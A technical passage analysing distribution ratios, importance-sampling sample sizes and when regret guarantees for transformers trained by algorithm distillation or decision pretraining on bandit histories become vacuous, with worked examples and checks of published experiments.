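Every action probability is at most 1, so uniform histories give $R\le A^T$. A lower bound comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves it for language models that interact with an environment, and the argument is the same here:

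$$R\;\ge\;\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E\,\|\,\mathrm{Alg}_0\big)\right]\right).$$

If the two algorithms differ by at least some minimum amount at each step, the sum grows in proportion to $T$ and $R$ grows exponentially. This also happens with many kinds of non-uniform data. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) study how to estimate one policy's value from data collected by another, which involves the same product of ratios. They find that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic estimator grows exponentially with the horizon.

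The ratio also counts differences that have no effect on reward. If two actions are equivalent and the expert always picks the first, uniform histories double $R$ at every step.

### Two arms and one informative pull

In a simple example with two arms, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Thompson sampling chooses its first arm at random. The reward identifies the good arm, which the algorithm then pulls in every later round.

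Under uniform histories the first step has factor 1 and each of the remaining $T-1$ steps has factor 2, so

$$R=2^{T-1}.$$

We can check this by counting. In a given task, Thompson sampling either pulls the good arm throughout or pulls the bad arm once and then the good arm from there on, each with probability 1/2. The uniform algorithm produces each of these sequences with probability $2^{-T}$, so the ratio is $2^{T-1}$ for both.

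At $T=20$, $R$ is 524,288. The previous section showed that $n$ training tasks then count as only $n/R$, which statisticians call the effective sample size. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the link between effective sample size and the chi-squared divergence as well known. Here, the effective sample size is literally the expected number of uniform histories that Thompson sampling could have produced. Among a million such histories, that number is a million divided by $R$, or about 1.9.

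Yet the task is easy to learn from uniform histories. Any pull reveals the good arm, so the first action and reward determine the label of every history with at least one pull. A model that learns this rule will also act correctly on Thompson sampling's histories, but $R$ is just as large for that model as for any other.

### How much of the growth comes from squared weights

$R$ is an average of squared weights under the context algorithm, so a few very large weights can determine its value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the weights instead, which reduces the effect of large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ never exceeds $1+\chi^2$ but can be arbitrarily far below it.

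The difference matters because each quantity gives the required sample size under different conditions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating an average under one distribution with samples from another requires a sample of about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, and that this is also sufficient, provided the logarithm of the weight stays close to its mean and the function has a bounded mean square under the target distribution. For a different class of functions, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) finds that the required sample size is of order $\chi^2$.

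In one example, Chatterjee and Diaconis compare a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success probability 0.5 to one with success probability 0.7. In a bandit, this corresponds to uniform histories of 100 pulls on two arms and an expert that pulls arm 1 with probability 0.7 every time. The factor per step is $2(0.7^2+0.3^2)=1.16$, so $R=1.16^{100}$, which is about 2.8 million, while $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is only about 3,700.

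The Hellinger distance in the regret proof is bounded, so it meets the condition on the function. This suggests that part of the growth in $R$ comes from the proof's use of squared weights. But learning a policy is harder than estimating one average, and $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ also grows exponentially with the horizon. In the example with one informative pull, every trajectory that Thompson sampling produces has the same ratio, so $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ and $R$ are both $2^{T-1}$.

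### Mixing whole trajectories or single steps

Adding some of the expert's own trajectories to the data can keep $R$ small at any horizon. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training trajectories comes entirely from the reduced expert and the rest from some other algorithm. The context distribution is then

$$P_0=\alpha P_E+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{other}}\;\ge\;\alpha P_E.$$

Any trajectory's probability under the expert is therefore at most $1/\alpha$ times its probability in the data, so $R\le1/\alpha$. If half the trajectories come from the expert, $R$ is at most 2, regardless of the task's length or the quality of the other half. This mixture is still a single context algorithm in the sense of the theorem, because it chooses one of its two component algorithms at the start and follows it to the end.

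The result is very different if the mixing happens at each step. Suppose the context algorithm follows the expert with probability $\alpha$ at every decision and otherwise picks uniformly. If the expert is deterministic, the context algorithm takes the expert's action with probability $\alpha+(1-\alpha)/A$, so

$$R=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)/A}\right)^{T}.$$

With five arms and $\alpha=0.5$, the context algorithm chooses the expert's arm 60% of the time. Over 200 steps, it chooses a different arm about 80 times, and the probability that it matches the expert at every step is $0.6^{200}$. The table compares the options for a deterministic expert with $T=200$ and $A=5$.

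| Training histories | $R$ | $\sqrt R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 1 | 1 |
| Whole trajectories, half from the expert | at most 2 | at most 1.4 |
| Expert or uniform choice at each step, $\alpha=0.5$ | $2\times10^{44}$ | $2\times10^{22}$ |
| Uniform | $5^{200}$, about $10^{140}$ | $8\times10^{69}$ |

A deterministic expert is the worst case for uniform data, but $R$ can still be huge with a more hesitant one. If the expert chose at random for its first 50 steps and was deterministic afterwards, $R$ would still be $5^{150}$, about $10^{105}$. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, also observe that the ratio can be exponential in $T$, which makes the bound vacuous.

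With per-step mixing at this horizon, the expert would have to make at least 99.57% of the choices to bring $R$ down to 2. A description such as "half expert, half random" is therefore not enough to calculate $R$, because it doesn't specify whether the data generator switched between algorithms within a trajectory.

Lin and colleagues' own description leaves room for confusion here. In an appendix, they test how the distribution ratio affects regret on five-armed bandits, with the context algorithm

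$$\mathrm{Alg}_0=\alpha\,\mathrm{Alg}_{\mathrm{TS}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Alg}_{\text{unif}},$$

where TS stands for Thompson sampling. An algorithm outputs action probabilities, so a weighted sum of two algorithms would literally mean mixing at each step. But they state that the ratio may scale as the smaller of $1/\alpha$ and $A^{O(T)}$. The term $1/\alpha$ is correct for whole trajectories and can be far too small for per-step mixing.

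Their main experiment supports the whole-trajectory reading. It uses the same formula with $\alpha=0.5$, and according to the text, the uniform policy and Thompson sampling generated 50,000 trajectories each. On this reading, the ratio in the appendix experiments is at most 10 for $\alpha=0.1$, at most 2 for $\alpha=0.5$ and exactly 1 for $\alpha=1$. For $\alpha=0$, the only general limit is $5^{200}$. The models' regret rose with the ratio, but by far less than these numbers would allow.

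"Expert trajectories" must come from the reduced expert, which for decision pretraining is Thompson sampling. Trajectories of optimal play, in which the labeller acts with full knowledge of the task, are not a substitute. The example with one informative pull shows this when half the records contain the good arm at every step and the other half are uniform. (Strictly, the theorem excludes a context algorithm that knows the task, but here the reduced expert is still Thompson sampling because one reward identifies the task.) Thompson sampling starts with the bad arm half the time. The optimal records never contain this mistake, so trajectories that start this way can come only from the uniform half, and their ratio is $2^{20}$ at $T=20$. The other trajectories have a ratio of about 1. The average is 524,288.5, so replacing half the uniform data with optimal play has not reduced $R$.

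### Infinite ratios

$R$ is infinite if the reduced expert can take an action that the context algorithm never takes after the same history, even if the expert takes it with a probability of only one in a billion. Actions that the context algorithm takes but the expert would avoid do not make $R$ infinite, however many there are. Liu and colleagues describe finite ratios as necessary for all methods that reweight one policy's data to evaluate another.

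The ratio can be infinite even when the histories come from a good algorithm. UCB is deterministic apart from ties, so it always pulls the same arm after a given history. Thompson sampling gives some probability to every arm that could still be the best. Decision pretraining on UCB histories therefore has $R=\infty$, while algorithm distillation on the same histories has $R=1$. The ratios differ because the labels in decision pretraining train the model to imitate Thompson sampling, while those in algorithm distillation train it to imitate UCB.

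Adding a little randomness to the context algorithm makes $R$ finite, but not necessarily small. If UCB picks one of five arms at random 10% of the time, it chooses each arm with probability at least 0.02. This guarantees only that $R\le50^T$, a weaker bound than the $5^T$ for uniform histories.

When $R$ is infinite, the model may still generalise correctly to the missing histories, but the training data contains no labels for them, however large the dataset.

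### Estimating the ratio from data

The obvious way to estimate $R$ is to calculate the weight $W_T$ for each logged history and average the squares. This requires both algorithms' action probabilities. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the related point that one generally cannot estimate the divergence between a language model and its data source without knowing the source's probabilities. They note an exception for training on a teacher whose probabilities are available.

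For decision pretraining, the logs may contain the context algorithm's probabilities, but the reduced expert's probabilities require a posterior calculation. That calculation is easy for simple simulated bandits but often infeasible for complex tasks. Using the trained model in place of the reduced expert would include the imitation error in the estimate.

Even with exact probabilities, the estimator is correct only on average, and its estimate from a single dataset is unreliable when $R$ is large. In the example with one informative pull, at $T=20$, a dataset of 1,000 uniform histories has a 99.8% chance of containing none that Thompson sampling could have produced. Every weight is then 0, so the estimate is 0, although $R$ is at least 1. Otherwise, the dataset usually contains one such history, and the estimate is 275 million, more than 500 times too high.

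The same problem is harder to notice in the binomial example. Most of $R$ comes from histories with around 84 or more pulls of arm 1 out of 100, and only about one uniform history in a trillion has that many. Chatterjee and Diaconis plot the standard deviation estimated from the weights for samples of up to a million. It stays fairly small, which would normally suggest that the sample is large enough. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{(R-1)/n}$, or about 1.7 for a million samples, when the quantity being estimated is only 1. They also prove that, for any chosen tolerance, this check is likely to pass by a sample size that does not depend on the two distributions, even though the sample size needed can be arbitrarily large.

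As an alternative check, they suggest dividing the largest weight in the sample by the sum of all weights and averaging this share over repeated samples. A large share means that one history dominates and the sample is too small. A small share suggests that the sample is large enough but doesn't prove it. Their counterexample has $N$ equally likely outcomes in the data, one of which carries about half of the target distribution's probability. Until that outcome appears in the sample, all the weights are equal and the check doesn't reveal the problem.

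If the reduced expert can be run in simulation, averaging $W_T$ over its own trajectories works better. In the binomial example, the expert reaches 84 pulls of arm 1 in roughly one run in a thousand, so a large simulation gives a reasonable estimate. At longer horizons this method fails too. For example, if an expert pulls the best of five arms with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.025, then over 200 steps with uniform histories, $R=4.0625^{200}$, or about $10^{122}$. A typical run contains 20 pulls of the other arms, but 54% of $R$ comes from runs that contain no such pulls, which occur with a probability of 7 in 10 billion. An estimate from 10,000 runs would typically be thousands of times too small.

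The average of $\log W_T$ is much easier to estimate, because no single run can dominate it. For the same expert, 100 simulated runs estimate it to within about 1%. By the inequality above, this gives a lower limit of roughly $10^{99}$ for $R$. A lower limit can show that a regret bound is vacuous but not that it is informative, because $R$ may be far larger. An upper limit requires knowing something about how the data were produced, such as the share of complete expert trajectories or a minimum probability for every action.

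## Checking whether a guarantee is vacuous at a given horizon

Given values for the distribution ratio, the covering number and the realizability error, the check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Write $L=\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)$ for the complexity term and set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1. If the model class contains the reduced expert, $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=0$ and only the data-dependent part of the gap remains. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $T$, so the gap has to be smaller than that:

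$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{R\,L}{n}}<T\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n>T^2R\,L.$$

This is a low bar, because it allows an average loss of almost 1 per decision. For the model to keep the $\sqrt T$ regret of a good expert, the gap must be no larger than $\sqrt T$, which requires

$$n>T^3R\,L.$$

The realizability error must also be below $1/(T^2R)$ to guarantee a gap below $T$, and below $1/(T^3R)$ to guarantee a gap below $\sqrt T$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=0.0001$ and $R=1$, the bound is vacuous from $T=100$ onwards, however many tasks the training data contains.

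In practice, one usually has only upper or lower limits for $R$ and $\log\mathcal N$, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Compare $n$ with $T^2\log(T/\delta)$. $R$ is at least 1 and $L$ is at least $\log(T/\delta)$, so if $n$ is smaller than this, the bound is vacuous for every model class and every dataset.
2. Insert upper limits for $R$ and $\log\mathcal N$ into $n>T^2RL$. If the inequality holds, this part of the gap is below $T$.
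3. If it fails, repeat the calculation with lower limits. A failure with upper limits may only mean that the limits are loose, while a failure with lower limits shows that the theorem's bound is vacuous.
4. Compare $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ with $1/(T^2R)$.
5. Add both parts of the gap to the expert's own regret and compare the total with $T$.

$L$ has to be recalculated whenever $n$ or $T$ changes, because the theorem counts models at an accuracy of $1/(nT)^2$.

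### Crossover horizons

With $n=100{,}000$ training tasks and $L=100$, the condition is $T^2R<1{,}000$. In algorithm distillation $R=1$, so the guarantee keeps the gap below $T$ up to $T=31$. If the histories are instead uniform over five actions and the expert is deterministic, $R=5^T$. Then $T^2R$ is 100 at $T=2$ and 1,125 at $T=3$, so the guarantee is vacuous by the third decision.

With a thousand times more data, these limits rise to 1,000 and 6. The distillation horizon grows with the square root of $n$, so it increases about 32-fold. With uniform histories, each additional decision requires more than five times as much data, so the horizon grows by only four decisions.

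The table gives the largest horizon at which the gap does not exceed $T$ or $\sqrt T$, with $L$ fixed at 100.

| Distribution ratio | $n=10^5$, gap at most $T$ | $n=10^5$, gap at most $\sqrt T$ | $n=10^8$, gap at most $T$ | $n=10^8$, gap at most $\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=1$ (distillation) | 31 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $R=2$ (half the trajectories from the expert) | 22 | 7 | 707 | 79 |
| $R=1.2^T$ | 11 | 6 | 36 | 23 |
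| $R=5^T$ (uniform, five actions, deterministic expert) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

A ratio of $1.2^T$ arises when the histories choose uniformly between two arms and the expert pulls arm 1 with probability 0.72 at every step. This preference for arm 1 is fairly mild, but it keeps the guarantee non-vacuous for less than half the horizon that distillation would allow.

For Thompson sampling, $5^T$ is only an upper bound. If the arms look alike at the start, the algorithm chooses its first arm uniformly at random, which removes one factor of 5 and raises the first limit in the last row from 2 to 3.

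The other inputs in this example also favor the guarantee. At the theorem's accuracy, each adjustable weight adds roughly $\log\big((nT)^2\big)$ to $\log\mathcal N$, which is about 30 for $n=100{,}000$ and $T=31$. A complexity term of 100 therefore corresponds to a model with about three weights. The example also sets the constant to 1. Using the explicit constants from the derivation instead, with $\log\mathcal N=94$ and $\delta=0.05$, lowers the distillation limit from 31 to 21.

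Holding $L$ fixed while $T$ grows is also optimistic, because the transformers that Lin and colleagues construct to imitate particular algorithms get larger with the horizon. For LinUCB, a version of UCB for rewards that are linear in known features, their upper bound on $\log\mathcal N$ grows like $T^{3.5}$. The number of training tasks needed then grows like $T^{5.5}$ for a gap below $T$ and like $T^{6.5}$ for a gap below $\sqrt T$. For Thompson sampling, the bound on $\log\mathcal N$ grows like $T^{1.75}$, so the corresponding numbers of tasks grow like $R\,T^{3.75}$ and $R\,T^{4.75}$. These rates omit logarithms and the dependence on the number of actions and features.

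### Adding the expert's own regret

A gap just below $T$ leaves no room for the expert's regret, so step 5 can overturn a pass. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a convenient bound for this step. On a bandit with $A$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the correct prior has average regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,A\,T\log A}.$$

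Suppose the distilled algorithm is Thompson sampling on five arms, again with $n=100{,}000$ and $L=100$. At $T=31$, the gap is 30.4 and the expert's bound is 11.2, which total 41.6, so the combined guarantee is vacuous. It is informative only from $T=7$ to $T=15$. Below 7 pulls, the expert's bound is nearly as large as the maximum possible regret, and above 15, the gap is too large. With a thousand times more data, this range widens to $T=5$ through $T=934$.

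For uniform histories with $R=5^T$ there is no such range, even with the larger dataset. The gap is small enough only for $T\le6$, and at those horizons the two parts together exceed $T$. Calculating the expert's regret directly could give a tighter bound there than this general one, but the guarantee would cover at most six pulls.

Passing the check also doesn't rule out high regret on some tasks, because all these bounds concern an average over tasks. A model with an average regret of 60 over 200 pulls could have a regret of 200 in 30% of tasks and zero in the rest.

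### The check applied to Lin and colleagues' experiments

Lin and colleagues trained a network with 8 layers, 4 attention heads and an embedding width of 32 on 100,000 trajectories of 200 steps. Step 1 of the check is enough to show that the guarantee is vacuous at this horizon. With $\delta=0.05$, $T^2\log(T/\delta)$ is about 332,000, more than three times the number of trajectories. Even for a class with a single model, the gap would be 364, while regret cannot exceed 200. Raising $\delta$ would not help, because $T^2\log(T/\delta)$ is still about 212,000 at $\delta=1$. With 100,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, no model class passes the check at a horizon above $T=113$.

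The size of the actual network makes the failure far larger. For a transformer, Lin and colleagues' upper limit on $\log\mathcal N$ is a constant times a logarithm times a factor for the architecture. To get this factor, one multiplies the number of heads by the embedding width, adds the width of the hidden layers, and multiplies the sum by the embedding width and the square of the number of layers. The description of the experiments omits the width of the hidden layers, but a common choice is four times the embedding width, or 128. The part that depends on the architecture is then

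$$8^2\times32\times(4\times32+128)=524{,}288.$$

This multiplies a logarithm that depends on the accuracy and on limits on the size of the weights. The logarithm is at least 35.7 here, so the complexity term is about 18.7 million if the constant is 1, which is 187 times the number of trajectories. The resulting gap is about 547,000 for $R=1$.

The assumed hidden width has little influence on the verdict. Removing the hidden layers from the count altogether would only halve the complexity term. Nor is the long horizon the only problem, because the term would exceed $n$ even for a task with a single decision. For this network and $T=200$, a gap below $T$ would require around 1.4 trillion trajectories, and a gap below $\sqrt T$ around 330 trillion. (Both figures allow for the slow growth of the logarithm with $n$.)

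Lin and colleagues used this network in two main experiments, and the theorem fits them to different degrees. In the first, the model imitated LinUCB on LinUCB's own histories, so $R=1$. The theorem on total reward assumes bounded rewards, but these rewards were unbounded because they had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. One could instead apply the argument to mean rewards, which were bounded, but rescaling would not change the outcome of the check.

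The second experiment used five arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and optimal-action labels. Half the histories came from Thompson sampling, so $R$ is at most 2 and the gap is up to 774,000. The mean rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For such tasks, always pulling the worst arm has an average regret of 133 over 200 pulls, so a guarantee is informative only if it is below 133. Choosing at random has an average regret of 67, so a guarantee must be below 67 to rule out random play. Lin and colleagues measured regret close to that of Thompson sampling, so the guarantee fails the check because it is loose, not because the model performed poorly.

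### A guarantee without either error term

Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound for decision pretraining that contains neither the distribution ratio nor an imitation error. It rests on their Assumption 1, which sets the trained model equal to the pretraining posterior:

$$M_\theta(a\mid s,D,\xi)=P_{\text{pre}}(a\mid s,D,\xi)\quad\text{for all }a,s,D,\xi.$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the trained model, $s$ is the current state, $D$ is the history of earlier episodes, and $\xi$ is the states and actions of the current episode. $P_{\text{pre}}$ is the distribution of the optimal action among pretraining records with the same $s$, $D$ and $\xi$. The equality has to hold for every history, including those that almost never appear in the training data.

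The second condition is compliance, which requires that the context algorithm not know the task. Proposition 6.4 in their paper states that two compliant sources of histories lead to the same $P_{\text{pre}}$ if they can produce the same set of histories. Uniform histories and Thompson sampling histories therefore yield the same model, although in Lin and colleagues' bound $R$ may be exponentially large for the first and is 1 for the second. The two results are consistent because a finite ratio multiplied by an error of zero is zero.

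"Can produce" is a much weaker requirement than a small ratio. A probability of one in a billion is enough for Proposition 6.4, because the assumption puts no limit on the amount of data. Deterministic UCB histories still do not meet the requirement, because they leave out histories that Thompson sampling can reach.

With these assumptions the model behaves exactly like posterior sampling, so Lee and colleagues can borrow a regret bound for that algorithm. It comes from Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it is of order

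$$H\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}.$$

Substituting $T=KH$ and dropping the logarithm gives $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. Corollary 6.2 in Lee and colleagues' paper then allows the tasks at deployment to have a different distribution from those in pretraining:

$$\text{Regret}\;\lesssim\;C\,H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}.$$

### The task ratio

The task ratio $C$ multiplies the bound. Because regret is never negative, giving each task up to $C$ times its former weight can increase the average regret by at most a factor of $C$.

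For example, if deployment has only one kind of task, and that kind made up a tenth of pretraining, then $C=10$. $C$ stays at 10 however many episodes the model plays, because the environment draws the task once and keeps it. $R$, by contrast, gains a factor with every action. However, $C$ multiplies the entire regret, including the part due to exploration, so better training cannot reduce its effect.

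$C$ can still be very large because it depends on how much detail is needed to describe a task. A decision process with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 mean rewards. If these are independent and each value is 1.1 times as likely at deployment as in pretraining, the ratio for the combination is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Small errors in a simulator can therefore make $C$ very large even if the number of episodes stays the same.

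The ratio is infinite if deployment includes tasks with zero probability in pretraining. This happens in one of Lee and colleagues' tests, in which an agent searches a 10-by-10 grid for a hidden goal. They pretrained on 80 goal positions and tested on the other 20. The model did well at finding the new goals, but Corollary 6.2 gives no guarantee for them.

### How many episodes the bound needs

Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, regret cannot exceed $KH$. With the constant set to 1 and the logarithm ignored, Lee and colleagues' bound is informative if

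$$C\,H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}<KH\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K>C^2H\,S^2A.$$

For $C=10$, $H=10$, $S=20$ and $A=5$, this requires more than $100\times10\times400\times5=2{,}000{,}000$ episodes, or 20 million decisions. With $C=1$, it would be 20,000 episodes. These problems are small because Lee and colleagues count the same situation at two different steps of an episode as two states, so 20 states over ten steps means an average of only two per step. Longer episodes usually increase $S$ as well as $H$.

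The gap in Lin and colleagues' bound becomes vacuous when the horizon is too long, whereas the regret bound for posterior sampling becomes informative only when the horizon is long enough.

The grid experiment has 100 positions, 5 actions and 100 steps per episode. Counting each position separately at every step gives 10,000 states, so the threshold is 50 billion episodes even for goals seen in pretraining, with $C=1$. Counting each position as a single state, as Osband and colleagues allow, would still give a threshold of 5 million. Lee and colleagues ran 40 episodes, for which even the smaller count gives a bound of about 1.4 million, compared with a maximum regret of 4,000. The network's context held 100 steps, while the bound stays above the maximum regret for at least the first 500 million steps.

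Restoring the missing factor $\log(SAT)$ from Osband and colleagues raises the threshold in the first example further, from 2 million to about 49 million episodes, with the constant still set to 1.

A sharper analysis of posterior sampling should lower the threshold. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves a bound that grows like $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for every prior. Apart from logarithms, this is the best possible worst-case growth with $K$ when the environment's rules may differ from step to step. The bound also has a term of order $S^2AH^2$ that grows only logarithmically with $K$. The leading term alone would put the threshold at 100,000 episodes. Including the second term raises it to 400,000, a fifth of the original figure.

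With the logarithms restored, however, the sharper result needs more episodes than the older one to become informative on this problem. Both terms in Goo and Hong's bound contain products of two logarithms, and with all constants set to 1, the threshold becomes roughly 430 million episodes. Adding states would not change this order, because the second term makes the new threshold grow like $S^2$ as well, but the true constants could. A threshold calculated from growth rates alone can evidently be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it is safer to use the full theorem.

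### What Assumption 1 leaves out

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption with a standard result for maximum likelihood, which they state for a finite class $\mathcal F$ that contains the correct model. With $n$ independent training samples,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{pre}}\big[\|M_\theta-P_{\text{pre}}\|_1^2\big]\le\frac{8\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The right side tends to zero as $n$ grows. But the left side averages over pretraining histories, while performance depends on the histories that the deployed model generates. Wang and colleagues point out that a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on those histories.

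Lee and colleagues say that approximate versions of their assumptions are easily possible but would obscure the main argument. One such version follows from the mixed players in the derivation of Lin and colleagues' bound. If the model acts first and posterior sampling finishes, then on the pretraining distribution of tasks

$$\text{Regret}(M_\theta)\le\text{Regret}(\text{posterior sampling})+T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{M_\theta}\big[\mathrm{TV}_t\big].$$

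$\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance between $M_\theta$ and $P_{\text{pre}}$ at step $t$, and the average is over the deployed model's own histories. Under Assumption 1, the sum is zero. Without that assumption, the extra term is below $T$ only if the average distance per step is below $1/T$.

This requirement conflicts with the need for many episodes. At the threshold of 2 million episodes, $T$ is 20 million, so the average distance has to be below $5\times10^{-8}$. If the deployed model's histories had exactly the same distribution as the training histories, and $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ were 100, the maximum-likelihood result would require about $8\times10^{16}$ training samples to guarantee a distance this small. A different distribution of histories would bring back a factor like $R$, and different tasks at deployment would multiply the error term by up to $C$.

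No proof can rule out all loss from small errors. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2021) that the regret of Thompson sampling with a wrong prior grows quadratically with the horizon in the worst case. With bounded rewards, the quadratic growth must stop when the regret reaches $T$.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) shows what a guarantee looks like when the model's error stays in the theorem. The model there predicts the outcomes of actions instead of the best action, and an algorithm uses those predictions to imitate Thompson sampling. The regret bound per decision is the usual one for Thompson sampling plus

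$$\sqrt{2\,\big(\ell(p_\theta)-\ell(p^*)\big)}.$$

The bracket is the model's excess prediction loss relative to a perfect model, summed over all actions and all $T$ steps. The bound contains no distribution ratio, but the penalty per decision does not shrink as $T$ grows.

Regret per decision cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous unless the total excess loss is below 0.5. If a model for five actions has an excess loss of 0.0001 per predicted outcome, the total is $0.0005\,T$, and the guarantee is vacuous from $T=1{,}000$ onwards, even before adding the regret of Thompson sampling.

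## Testing whether the trained model is as bad as the bound allows

Lin and colleagues' model had regret close to that of Thompson sampling at a horizon where their theorem guarantees nothing. The exponential ratio may come only from the proof, or perhaps some models do have regret as large as the bound allows, but theirs was not one of them. A small example shows whether such large regret is possible.

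### A case in which the exponential is real

This counterexample is not from a published paper, but it can be checked by counting alone. It uses the two-armed task in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so the first pull reveals the good arm. The training histories are uniform and the labels are optimal actions, which gives $R=2^{T-1}$.

Suppose the model class contains only Thompson sampling and a flawed copy of it. The copy behaves identically with one exception. If pulls 2 to $T/2$ all chose the same arm, it pulls the bad arm throughout the second half. In a uniform history, those $T/2-1$ pulls all choose the same arm with probability

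$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{T/2-1}=2^{\,2-T/2}.$$

At $T=200$ this is about $3\times10^{-30}$, so a dataset of 100,000 histories will almost certainly not contain the pattern. In that case, each label in the dataset has the same probability under both models, so their likelihoods are equal and training may return either one.

At deployment, the copy produces the pattern itself. It finds the good arm with its first pull and stays with it until step $T/2$, then switches to the bad arm and loses $T/2$, or 100 units of reward, compared with Thompson sampling.

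The class contains the correct model, so $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}=0$, and the covering number is only 2. Any theorem that makes no further assumptions about the model class must therefore allow a loss of $T/2$ until $n$ is of order $2^{T/2}$, or roughly $\sqrt R$. Lin and colleagues' bound requires $n$ to exceed $R$ times a polynomial in $T$. Most of this gap disappears if the copy switches later. If it switches after pull $m$, the pattern has probability $2^{2-m}$ and the loss is $T-m$. With $T=200$ and $m=180$, the copy loses 20, and detecting it takes about $2^{178}$ histories, compared with $R=2^{199}$.

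The earlier the copy switches, the more reward it loses. With 100,000 histories and $m=20$, there is a 68% chance that no history contains the pattern, and the copy then loses 180 of the 200 available rewards. Ten times as much data only allows $m$ to grow by three or four before the pattern is as likely to be missing again. With a million histories, the chance that it is missing is 2% at $m=20$ but 79% at $m=24$.

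*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related lower bound on the amount of passively collected data needed to learn a good policy for one decision process. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy requires data of order at least $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$. A bandit has one state, so the exponent is zero and the bound does not by itself imply that the two-armed task is hard. The difficulty in the counterexample arises because the copy can respond differently to every history, as if each were a separate state.

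The copy is contrived. The posterior never changes after the first pull, so the copy's behavior depends on a detail of the history that has no bearing on which arm is better. Restricting the class to models that depend only on the posterior would exclude the copy and make the ratio unnecessary. An ordinary transformer has no such restriction, so only experiments can show whether training produces anything like the copy.

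### Lin and colleagues' experiments

Lin and colleagues tested distillation on linear bandits with ten actions, each described by five numbers. The mean rewards depended on five hidden weights that differed between tasks. They ran the trained model on 500 simulated tasks of 200 steps and compared it with LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a rule that always picks the action with the highest average reward so far. The model came close to LinUCB, which it had been trained to imitate, and outperformed the other two.

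They attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity. A follow-up experiment supports this: when they distilled UCB on five-armed bandits, an easier problem, the model's regret curve overlapped UCB's. The win over Thompson sampling means less, because their version assumed normally distributed weights when the true weights were uniform, so it did not sample from the correct posterior.

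In the decision-pretraining experiment, the model closely followed Thompson sampling at each step and in total regret. UCB did better than both. The model therefore seems to have learned the reduced expert, as the theory predicts, rather than the best available strategy.

In the appendix test that varied the share of Thompson sampling histories, regret rose with the distribution ratio. But even the model trained only on uniform histories tracked Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps. Lin and colleagues note that this is better than their theory predicts.

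Counting the training histories suggests why the agreement might end there. Once Thompson sampling finds a good arm, it often gives that arm more than half of all pulls. The table shows how many uniform histories have one arm with more than half of the pulls.

| Pulls so far | Expected number of histories, out of 100,000, with at least half the pulls on one arm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 116 |
| 60 | 0.1 |
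| 200 | $1.5\times10^{-15}$ |

The training data includes such histories at step 30 but almost certainly none at step 200. Two less interesting explanations are that Thompson sampling still spreads its pulls widely in the first 30 steps, so its histories resemble uniform ones, and that differences in regret take time to add up.

This test also cannot isolate the effect of $R$, because changing the histories changes the imitation error too.

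### The effect of more varied histories

Lee and colleagues also trained on histories from a random policy, yet their model matched Thompson sampling for 500 steps. Their random policy was different. For each history, they drew random arm frequencies and mixed them with a single randomly chosen arm, which received a weight between 0.1 and 1. In about a tenth of the histories the weight was 1, so only that arm appeared.

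The two-armed counterexample shows how much this can matter. Suppose each training history has its own probability of pulling arm 1, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The pattern that exposes the copy then has probability $4/T$, or 2% at $T=200$. Around 2,000 of 100,000 histories would contain it, and training would reject the copy. The distribution ratio becomes

$$R=\frac{(T+1)^2}{4},$$

which is about 10,100 at $T=200$, instead of $2^{199}$. A data source can therefore be random, and ignore all rewards, without having an exponential ratio.

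Lee and colleagues also used different reward noise and a different network from Lin and colleagues, so the comparison does not prove that the histories caused the different results. It is still a reason to check what "random" means in a description of training data.

### Longer horizons and shifted rewards

In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their models did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or to more steps than in training, but they give no measurements. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model still performed well when they changed the amount of reward noise, and on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 after training only on normally distributed rewards.

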